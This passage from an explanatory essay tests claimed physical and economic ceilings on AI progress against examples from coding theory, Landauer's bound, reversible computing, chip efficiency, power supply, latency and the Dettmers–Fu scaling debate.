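| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| First turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 |
| Low-density parity-check code, simulated, 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 |

A turbo code encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in a scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns, each giving the other its estimate of how likely every bit is to be a 1. When Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented the method in Geneva, a common reaction was that they must have made a 3 dB error. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year. Low-density parity-check codes came even closer to the Shannon limit. They were a version of codes Robert Gallager had invented by 1962, which the field had largely forgotten for more than 30 years.

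Long before that, some coding theorists had thought their subject was finished. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave what is remembered as the "coding is dead" talk. Costello and Forney suggest he meant that algebraic coding, the dominant approach of the time, had reached diminishing returns. The codes that closed the gap came from a different tradition and needed electronics roughly a million times faster than those of 1971.

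The same field had another limit, which did not hold. Sequential decoding searches a tree of possible messages and backs up when a branch looks wrong. Above a "cutoff rate", which is lower than capacity, the average amount of searching grows exponentially. *From Sequential Decoding to Channel Polarization and Back Again* (Arıkan, 2019) describes an example by James Massey that shows how much this limit depends on using a single decoder. Suppose a channel sends one byte (eight bits) at a time and loses one byte in ten. Its capacity is 7.2 bits per byte sent, and Massey's formula puts the cutoff rate for a single decoder at about 3.3. If each of the eight bit positions has its own code and decoder instead, the eight cutoff rates add up to 6.9, though the channel and its capacity are unchanged. The total is higher because a lost byte can leave the single decoder with as many as 256 values to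 search, but each of the eight with only two.

A scheme by Mark Pinsker raises the cutoff rate to capacity on a very general class of channels, but it is too complex to use. Arıkan concludes that sequential decoding never faced a barrier "in a fundamental sense", and his polar codes grew out of the search for a practical way to raise the cutoff rate.

### Changing the channel

Capacity is a property of a particular channel, and engineers can sometimes send data over a different one. The last version of the V.34 telephone modem sent 33,600 bits per second at up to 3,429 symbols per second, or 9.8 bits per symbol. By Shannon's formula, that requires an SNR of at least 2^9.8 − 1, about 890, which is close to what a good telephone line offered. The next standard, V.90, reached 56,000 bits per second in 1998 without any coding, because it let users send data directly over the digital backbone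 that telephone companies had by then installed.

Radio engineers got a larger gain from extra antennas. The formula W log₂(1 + SNR) describes a link with one antenna at each end. Telatar, in *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels* (1999), describes a link with several by a matrix, with one entry for each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas. He works out two extreme cases, which for n antennas at each end and a total transmitted power of P times the noise come to:

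- If all the paths are identical, the capacity is log₂(1 + n²P) bits per use of the channel.
- If each transmitting antenna reaches only its own receiving antenna, it is n log₂(1 + P/n).

With P = 100, one antenna at each end gives 6.7 bits. Four at each end, with the same total power, give 10.6 bits if the paths are identical and 18.8 if they are separate. The separate paths give more because they multiply the logarithm, while identical paths strengthen one signal and so only increase the quantity inside it.

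Real links lie between these cases. *Capacity Limits of MIMO Channels* (Goldsmith, Jafar and colleagues, 2003) reports that the capacity of a multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) link grows in proportion to the smaller of its two antenna counts if walls and other objects scatter the waves enough to create independent paths and the receiver has perfect estimates of those paths. The paper calls the assumptions behind the early predictions somewhat unrealistic and shows that the gain depends heavily on them. The gain was still large enough that, according to TU Berlin's *Degrees of Freedom and Multiplexing Gain*, every modern wireless standard from Wi-Fi to 5G uses multiple antennas. Shannon's theorem applies to these links too, so no code can exceed the capacity of a given set of antennas in given surroundings.

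### Four questions for a claimed ceiling

The same questions apply to a claim about AI as to one about modems:

1. What does the derivation assume? This includes assumptions its author had no reason to write down, and any premise that connects the result to the ceiling.
2. Which of those assumptions can a designer change? A regulator may fix the bandwidth of a radio link, while the number of antennas is up to the engineer. An assumption that nobody can change may still be one that nobody has established.
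3. What quantity does the derivation bound? It may be joules, bits per second or tokens of text, and people may be able to get more of the capability they care about from the same amount of it.
4. How far are present systems from the bound? The answer should be a number where possible, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) if the distance is large, along with how fast systems are closing it.

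## Energy limits, from Landauer's bound to the power grid

A claim that energy will cap AI can refer to a law of thermodynamics or to the supply of electricity. The law sets a minimum amount of heat for some operations inside any possible computer, but present chips use roughly a million times more energy than it requires. The supply of electricity depends on how fast people build power stations and transmission lines. No physical law fixes that supply, but it affects what companies can build this year.

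### Deriving Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that only logical operations that destroy information must turn some minimum amount of energy into heat. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, credits Landauer with the correct statement and rejects John von Neumann's guess from the 1950s that every logical operation must produce such heat. Resetting a bit to 0 whatever it held before destroys information because nobody can tell afterwards what the bit was, whereas flipping a bit can be undone by flipping it again.

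The derivation needs only a one-bit memory and the second law of thermodynamics. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, set it out roughly like this:

1. The memory holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For equally likely states it is k times the natural logarithm of their number, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Two states give k ln 2.
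2. Erasure puts the memory in state 0 for certain. With one possible state its entropy is zero, so it has lost k ln 2.
3. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
4. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q is at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. The four steps don't depend on whether the memory uses transistors or magnets, so the bound applies to any kind of memory.

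Ordinary logic gates erase information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. With random inputs, the gate loses an average of about 1.2 bits per operation, so it must dissipate at least about 1.2 kT ln 2 of energy per operation on average.

### The experiments

For about fifty years nobody could measure so little heat. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues did it with a glass bead two micrometres across in water. A laser beam jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating a trap for the bead at each point. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. At full laser power the barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT high, so random knocks from water molecules would have pushed the bead over it only about once in 3,000 seconds.

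To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT by reducing the laser power over one second. They then moved the water cell sideways with increasing speed, so that the water dragged the bead towards the left trap. They stopped the cell and raised the barrier again. They used the same procedure whichever trap the bead started in, and it started equally often in each.

They calculated the heat from the drag force and the bead's recorded path, and averaged a few hundred runs at each setting. Slower erasures produced less heat, with the average following kT ln 2 plus a term inversely proportional to the duration. On the fitted curve, a ten-second erasure produced about 1.5 kT. When they fitted the limit for an infinitely slow erasure as a free parameter, they got 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT. The error on each measured point was about 0.15 kT.

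Some individual erasures released less heat than the bound, and a few absorbed heat, because the water molecules happened to push the bead the right way. This is consistent with the derivation, which concerns averages. The evidence is weaker because the averages include only runs in which the bead ended up on the correct side, at least 95% of runs at the settings used in the fit. The bound is lower for an erasure that may fail, 0.49 kT at 95% success by the experimenters' formula. They treated the successful runs as an approximation to perfect erasure.

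Later experiments with other kinds of memory gave consistent results. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) reviews a test with nanomagnets and adds one with a micro-mechanical system. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test with a single atom, as well as an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing anything and dissipated much less than kT ln 2, as Landauer's argument predicts.

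The most precise result in this group uses a tiny vibrating beam as the memory. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, report that erasures lasting about 100 times the beam's relaxation time, or roughly a fifth of a second, come within 1% of the bound. The relaxation time, about two milliseconds, is how long the beam takes to settle to the temperature of the air. In a faster erasure the heat has no time to escape, so the memory warms up. If friction is negligible, the minimum work then rises 44%, from kT ln 2 to kT. Actual fast erasures take more work than that, though a procedure found by machine learning does a one-millisecond erasure with a quarter of the work that the simplest procedure takes.

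### What the bound assumes

Landauer's bound holds at any speed, but erasure must be slow to reach it. Faster erasure dissipates more energy than this minimum.

Cooling a computer lowers its Landauer bound, but the energy needed for refrigeration at least cancels the saving. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at -269°C, about 4 kelvin, and uses an estimated five times the limit to flip. At that temperature kT ln 2 is about 70 times smaller than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator delivers about 70 times as much heat to the room as it removes from the chip, because that is the ratio of the two temperatures. The minimum total is therefore still kT ln 2 at room temperature, and real refrigerators use more energy than an ideal one. Amir notes that cooling considerably shrinks the device's claimed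 million-fold advantage over today's chips.

Cooling therefore helps only if the surroundings are already cold. Deep space, at about 2.7 kelvin, would lower the bound by a factor of about 110 from its room-temperature value, but only for a computer that could radiate its heat away at that temperature.

The most important premise of Landauer's bound is that the computer erases information. Von Neumann had assumed that computing requires erasure, and Landauer's result left open whether it does. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that it does not.

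### Computing without erasing

Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in steps that can each be undone. He and Landauer explained how in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Scientific American, 1985), using a gate invented by Edward Fredkin. The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input always passes through unchanged, and the gate swaps the other two only if the first is 1.

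A controlled-swap gate computes a AND b on its second line when the inputs are a on the first line, 0 on the second and b on the third. If a is 0, nothing moves and the second output is 0. If a is 1, the gate swaps the second and third lines, so the second output is b. The third line carries a leftover bit. The inputs can always be recovered from the three outputs, so the gate erases no information and Landauer's bound does not apply to it.

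The leftover bits accumulate, and erasing them would again dissipate energy. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer into blank memory and then run the computation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value. The only new information left in the machine is the answer. When a language model picks its next token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the answer is about 17 bits, while computing it takes billions of FLOP.

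The method has several costs:

- It takes more steps, because the machine has to run forwards and then backwards.
- It takes more memory. Bennett's first scheme records every step until the machine undoes it. He later showed how to save memory by undoing the work in stages, which means computing some parts more than once.
- It is slow. Charging a wire abruptly wastes energy as heat, while raising the voltage gradually wastes less. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, puts the trade at roughly one for one, so a circuit running ten times slower loses about a tenth as much.
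- Errors still need correcting. A correction throws away the record of what went wrong, and that is an erasure.

*RENESIS* warns that when one of these slow-charging gates in a partly reversible design erases a bit, it loses the full electrical energy stored on the wire, which is far more than kT ln 2.

Reversible hardware is well behind the theory. Michael Frank, who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, now works for Vaire Computing, a London company. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy from one operation for use in the next. In May, Kahn (2025) reported that the company claimed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this. When tested that August, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science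 News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Outside engineers called the result exciting but said that Vaire still had to scale the approach up and that it would take a long time to become mainstream.

A 30% saving is a factor of 1.4, while the theory allows unlimited savings. Larger savings have been reported for designs. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a reversible circuit that would lose only about a thirtieth of the energy that enters it in each clock cycle. Landauer's bound is a fundamental limit on erasing bits, not on computation in general, but it would be a mistake to count on a reversible AI chip in the next few years.

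### How far present chips are from the bound

Landauer's bound is in joules per erased bit, and AI engineers count FLOP, so comparing the two requires an estimate of how many bits a chip must erase per FLOP. Forethought, a research organisation, made one in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note it describes as rough. At room temperature the bound allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It estimates that present chips achieve about 10^13, which is a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the limit.

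The table shows how much this answer depends on its inputs. Its second row uses the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put its energy efficiency at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers.

| Case | Erasures per FLOP | Bound, FLOP per joule | Chip, FLOP per joule | Gap, orders of magnitude |
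|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's, 8-bit | 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^13 | 6.5 |
| 16-bit, H100 | 20 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 7.0 |
| 8-bit, a chip ten times better | 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^14 | 5.5 |
| 8-bit, ordinary gates | 120 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 10^13 | 5.4 |
| 8-bit, ordinary gates, 30 times the energy per bit | 120 | 8 × 10^16 | 10^13 | 3.9 |

Changing the precision or the chip changes the gap by at most an order of magnitude, but the assumed number of bit erasures per FLOP matters more. Ten is close to the minimum for any 8-bit multiplication, and a circuit could get that low only if nearly all of its intermediate steps were reversible. Ho and colleagues describe a standard 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit version has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, and if each erases about one bit, the total is about 120 erasures per multiplication.

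The last row accounts for the energy needed to store bits reliably. A bit held by only kT ln 2 of energy would constantly flip at random. Ho and colleagues think that storing it dependably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and present chips turn that energy into heat whenever a transistor switches. With both adjustments, the gap falls from about 3 million to about 8,000. Forethought's figure is best read as the distance to Landauer's bound. A chip that erases bits in the usual way would reach its efficiency limit well before that bound.

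### A bound on one kind of chip

Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch asked the narrower question of how efficient chips can become with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present processors. They estimated that switching a transistor takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and that a 4-bit FLOP requires between 30 and 3,000 switches. They added the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, found that leakage current was probably negligible, and drew random values from these ranges to get a distribution for the maximum efficiency.

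The middle of the distribution is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit figure, the paper divides by 16, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If energy grew only in proportion to the length of the numbers, the same estimate would allow an 840-fold gain.

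Ho and colleagues' definition of a CMOS chip excludes reversible logic, analogue and optical computing, designs that compute inside the memory, and carbon nanotube wiring. They say their conclusions hold only while the industry keeps using the present kind of hardware. The factor of 200 is therefore an assumption-dependent limit, like Abbe's, but it has weaker support. Abbe derived an exact formula from his premises, whereas Ho and colleagues combined ranges that rested on their own judgement, such as a minimum supply voltage of 0.1 volts.

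Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors, the family the H100 belongs to. At that pace, closing the gap of a factor of 207 would take about 21 years from 2023, and closing the gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 58. The pace may change long before either gap closes.

### The quantum speed limit

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to change into a state reliably distinguishable from its present one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Each logical operation requires such a change, so a computer with energy E can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change this limit, because each one slows down in proportion.

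Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually quoted as mc²/h, where h is the unreduced Planck constant. For a kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics objected to Bremermann's reasoning, partly because he misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

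An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, 35 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's number. Almost all of the energy in an ordinary computer is locked up in the mass of its atoms, where the computer can't use it, while Lloyd's calculation assumes that every joule does logic. The law still holds, and Lloyd reports that certain quantum logic gates run as fast as their interaction energy allows.

The quantum speed limit matters little for AI, as a comparison with Landauer's bound shows. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If a chip spent only that much energy on each operation, the quantum limit would still allow each of its gates to run 1.7 × 10^13 times a second, far above the H100's clock rate of 1.8 × 10^9 cycles a second. A chip that erases bits would therefore reach Landauer's bound before the quantum limit.

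### The supply of electricity

The electricity grid sets a different limit, on how many joules a company can get each second. The energy a training run uses is its total FLOP divided by the hardware's FLOP per joule. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s working at their rated efficiency would use 7 × 10^12 joules, or about 2 gigawatt-hours, which costs about $200,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real runs use several times more energy, since chips rarely reach their rated speed and the cooling and networking also need power.

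Getting a large amount of power in one place soon has been a bigger obstacle for companies than the price of electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. One gigawatt can run about 1.4 million H100s, counting only the chips. At full speed, they would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in two hours and a 10^29 FLOP run in a little over two years. Ten gigawatts would finish the larger run in less than three months. The run is possible with either supply, but the amount of power determines how long it takes.

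In March 2025 Forethought estimated that data centres used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. It suggested that AI's share could perhaps rise a hundredfold even without any growth in generation. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030. According to the agency, a typical data centre built for AI uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest then under construction would use 20 times as much.

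An increase in data-centre electricity use from 415 to 945 terawatt-hours is a factor of 2.3 in six years. If chips keep doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, each joule will do about 4.7 times as much computing by 2030, provided operators replace their old chips. If AI's share of data-centre electricity also rises from 15% to 50%, AI computing will grow about 35-fold over the six years, or around 80% a year. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the computation in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. A single run can take a larger share of the total for a while, but sustaining that pace would need either more electricity than the agency projected or chips that improve faster than they have.

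A company can let a training run take longer, and chip efficiency, AI's share of the power supply and the supply itself can all increase, though slowly. The agency reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and judged about a fifth of planned data-centre projects to be at risk of delay. Developers can shorten the wait by choosing sites where the grid has spare capacity, generating power on site, or splitting a training run across several sites.

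## Signal speed, data movement and the claim that chips have stopped improving

More electricity lets a company run more chips, but the chips have to exchange results, and no signal can travel faster than light. A processor running at 5 GHz starts a new clock cycle every 200 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Light travels 6 cm in that time, about twice the width of a large AI chip.

Signals inside a chip are slower than light. A wire's resistance and capacitance both delay the signal, and both grow with length, so doubling the length of a bare wire quadruples the delay. Engineers therefore split long wires into segments joined by amplifying gates called repeaters, which makes the delay grow only in proportion to length. Markov reported in 2014 that 50 to 80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, and that one clock cycle was far too short for a signal to cross the whole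 chip.

Delays between data centres are much longer. Light takes 13 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km, roughly the width of the United States, in a vacuum, and 20 milliseconds one way in glass fibre, where it travels about a third slower. How much this matters depends on how engineers divide the work among the GPUs (graphics processors such as the H100). Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes several methods, including data parallelism and tensor parallelism. In data parallelism, each GPU processes different text, and the GPUs combine their results once per update of the model's parameters. In tensor parallelism, GPUs split individual matrix multiplications and have to exchange numbers after nearly every one.

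A three-month training run that makes 15 million updates has about half a second for each. If two distant sites use data parallelism between them, the 20-millisecond delay takes up about 4% of that time. With tensor parallelism, each layer needs about four exchanges per update, because it has two multiplications in both the forward and backward passes and an exchange follows each one. A 120-layer model therefore needs about 480 exchanges, which would take 9.6 seconds at 20 milliseconds each. So distant sites can share a training run, but only if they exchange results rarely. They also need enough fibre, because each site has to send two terabytes per update for a model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, but the speed of light doesn't limit how many fibres a company can lay.

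### Fisher's bound

The speed of light also limits how much a computation can gain from extra processors. In 1988 Fisher published a four-page proof, which Markov reviews. It assumes that processors have a finite size and sit in a grid, and that signals between them travel at a finite speed. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. In one step, a signal gets only as far as a neighbouring processor.
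2. After t steps, an answer can depend only on processors within t places of it. There are about t² of these on a flat machine and t³ in a solid one, or t^d in d dimensions.
3. Each of them has done at most t steps of work, so the answer depends on at most about t^(d+1) steps in total.
4. A single processor could do all that work itself, one step at a time. If the best method for a single processor takes T steps, t^(d+1) must be at least T, so t is at least T^(1/(d+1)).

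For a computation of T = 10^24 steps, the lower bound is 10^8 steps on a flat machine and 10^6 on a solid one, however many processors the machine has. The improvement from the third dimension requires adding layers as the machine grows, so a chip with only two or three layers gets none of it.

In abstract models of parallel computing, any two processors can exchange a number in one step. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns then takes about 15 steps, one for all the multiplications and 14 to add the products in pairs. The ordinary method needs 2 × 10^12 operations, so Fisher's bound gives about 13,000 steps on a flat machine.

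Markov finds the communication limit set by the speed of light reasonably tight. Light crosses only about two chip widths per clock cycle, whereas chips are still a factor of millions away from Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase a bit. Wires now cause most of the delay in a chip, and communication limits the speed of many parallel programs.

For a whole training run, however, the speed of light alone is a very loose limit. Fisher's bound leaves out constants, such as how much a processor does in one step. If a chip doing 10^15 FLOP per second sat on every 10 cm square of a plain, the work that could affect a result at the centre within time t would be 10^17 × πc²t³/3 FLOP, where c is the speed of light in metres per second. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about half a millisecond. The machine would need six trillion chips, spread over a radius of 140 km, and more than a thousand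 times the world's electricity supply.

### When latency would limit a training run

Latency is the delay before an exchange between chips completes. Present training methods reach a latency limit much sooner than Fisher's bound, because they update the model many times in sequence. Epoch AI derives this "latency wall" for a model with N parameters. It assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues found to make the best use of a given amount of computation. With batches of B tokens, the run makes 20N/B updates. Each requires four exchanges per layer, so

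minimum training time = 80 × N × layers × latency / B

With a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters and requires 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The minimum training time is proportional to the number of parameters, and total computation grows with the square of that number, so the minimum time grows with the square root of the computation. With the same settings, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes at least half an hour, however many GPUs it uses.

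When Epoch AI made its estimate in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, runs would reach the latency limit around 2032 or 2033. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumes nine months of training and larger batches but counts more sources of delay, and puts the limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. It projects that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will be possible by 2030, and calls latency a "distant constraint".

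Data movement becomes a problem sooner. Multiplying two matrices with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ FLOP but moves only 3d² numbers in and out of memory. For d = 1,000, that is 667 FLOP per number moved, so a GPU spends most of its time on arithmetic. For d = 10, it is fewer than 7, and the GPU mostly waits for data. Spreading a training run over more GPUs splits the matrices into smaller pieces, which lowers this ratio. Epoch AI calculated that three-month runs would start to use their hardware inefficiently at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which it expected the industry to reach around 2027.

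Both thresholds are assumption-dependent limits. Light travels 2.7 km in 9 microseconds, yet the GPUs in one server sit within about a metre of each other. Almost all the delay therefore comes from the time that hardware and software take to start and coordinate each exchange. This latency has been hard to reduce, and Epoch AI found that it had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of GPU performance. The assumption about batch size looks easier to change. With a more optimistic estimate of the largest useful batch, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28.

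### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for making AI models run efficiently, thinks the end of scaling is much closer. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) accuses people who forecast AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever humans can) of forgetting that "computation is physical". Useful computing requires moving distant information together and then combining it locally. Smaller transistors make the combining much more efficient but help much less with the moving. For example, a processor's larger caches, the small memories that hold data it needs soon, use the same technology as its smallest but are slower because they are further away. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says a chip capable of 10^19 FLOP per second would be easy to make, but no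 memory could supply it with data fast enough.

He then applies this to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. One component, attention, gathers information from other tokens, and another processes the result for each token separately. Dettmers argues that these are the simplest ways of doing the two necessary jobs, and concludes that the transformer is "close to physically optimal" and that further research on it will bring diminishing returns.

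He claims that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. He says gains since then came from features that could each be added only once, such as faster memory stacked beside the processor and shorter number formats, first 16 bits, then 8, then 4. He cites his own research on number formats to argue that even shorter ones would only trade memory savings against speed. He also expects better ways of connecting the GPUs in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

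These points support his general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal improvement takes several times the resources of the one before. In physics, he notes, experiments have become vastly more expensive while the standard model of particles remains incomplete. AI avoided this problem for a while because GPUs also improved exponentially, so the cost of steady progress grew roughly linearly. He argued that this offset was gone and gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further improvement became physically infeasible.

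### Fu's reply

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. He replied with a post called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of it, Fu made three points about hardware:

- Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the FLOP their chips could deliver. When models answer users, the share is often in single digits.
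- Training with 4-bit numbers could make the same chips do more.
- Today's models trained on older hardware, so they don't yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

Meta's account of training Llama 4 Behemoth supports the first point. Nesov quotes Meta as reporting 390 trillion FLOP per second per GPU with 8-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion at that precision, so if Meta used H100s, it reached about 20% of that.

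This figure doesn't settle the argument, because GPUs often sit idle while they wait for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The two men disagree about how much of that time software can recover. Raising utilization from 20% to 60% would triple a chip's useful output, and switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers might double it again. The company's summary refers to "the next order of magnitude". Since the computation in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, a factor of ten would equal less than a year and a half of growth. It would also be the kind of gain that Dettmers says can happen only once. Fu's third point doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns chips that had not yet produced a model.

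They also debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where they agreed that AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, had become very useful. Fu said agents could now help write GPU kernels, the work that would recover idle capacity.

### Which premises are physical

Dettmers calls the limit physical, but his premises come from different places.

| Premise | Kind | What could change it |
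|---|---|---|
| Information takes longer to arrive from further away | Physical law | Nothing, though designers can shorten the distance |
| Memory can't keep up with arithmetic | Chip design | Stacked memory, more memory on the processor, faster links |
| Number formats stop paying off at 4 bits | Chip design | Training methods that tolerate shorter formats |
| The transformer is nearly optimal | Model design | A better architecture |
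| GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 | Economic trend | New prices and new chips |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Economic trend | A cheaper source of progress |

Only the first row is a law, and it doesn't determine when a ceiling would be reached. Even there, Dettmers's statement that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of distance depends on design. It is true of the delay in a bare wire but not in one with repeaters. Fisher's derivation covers every arrangement of processors in space, but Dettmers's claim that the transformer is nearly optimal has no comparable derivation. Showing that an architecture is nearly optimal in the same sense would require defining the task and proving that no other architecture could do it with far fewer resources.

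The forecast of one or two years depends mainly on the last two rows, which can be checked.

### Chip prices and models through late 2026

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks FLOP per second per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation but excluding electricity and cooling. In a chart of similar data by Ponce, the best performance per dollar rose about 100-fold between 2008 and 2022, or 39% a year, with the fastest growth after 2017. The series uses only 32-bit numbers, so the gain can't come from shorter number formats. But the first and last chips in the series are gaming cards, and it measures arithmetic speed without accounting for the memory needed to keep a large model running.

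Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. It measures performance in bit-operations, which multiply the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so halving the length does not by itself improve the score. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much computation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is wrong if it refers to arithmetic per dollar, because nearly all of that gain would have had to come in the first two or three years.

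The claim that chips have stopped improving is more defensible as a statement about useful work. Epoch AI found that the largest run an H100 can train efficiently is smaller than that of its predecessor, the A100, because its memory and network connections improved less than its arithmetic. More recent data suggest that useful work can also grow faster than arithmetic capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That amounts to about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computation. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, relays a larger claim for Nvidia's next generation, ten times the performance per watt of the previous one on the DeepSeek-R1 model. This figure comes from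 a customer's test that Nvidia publicized, covers one model and does not include price.

In a transformer's basic attention, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *AI scaling* also lists a test in which Epoch AI measured how long models took to begin answering as the input grew. The delay grew quadratically for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost linearly for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. It isn't clear from the timings how the Claude models achieve this, and more parallel hardware could be part of the explanation. Still, the results weaken the claim that little remains to be gained in how models gather distant information.

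Dettmers's account of cost has a different problem. Before he wrote, Epoch AI had estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so better chips had never come close to offsetting the exponential cost of scaling. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the computation used for frontier training at fivefold a year. If chips improve by 49% a year, the remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from spending more, training for longer or using a larger share of a company's chips for training. Scaling would therefore continue more slowly if chips stopped improving.

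Spending is harder to keep increasing indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to build it. It concludes that laboratories could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. Dettmers named the same period, but Epoch AI expects slower growth after it, caused by the time it takes to build.

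Models had not stopped improving by late 2026. *Trends in AI* shows that the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. That average could hide a recent slowdown, but the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, show no sign of one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the testers' standard software around the model and 99.9% with OpenAI's own software.

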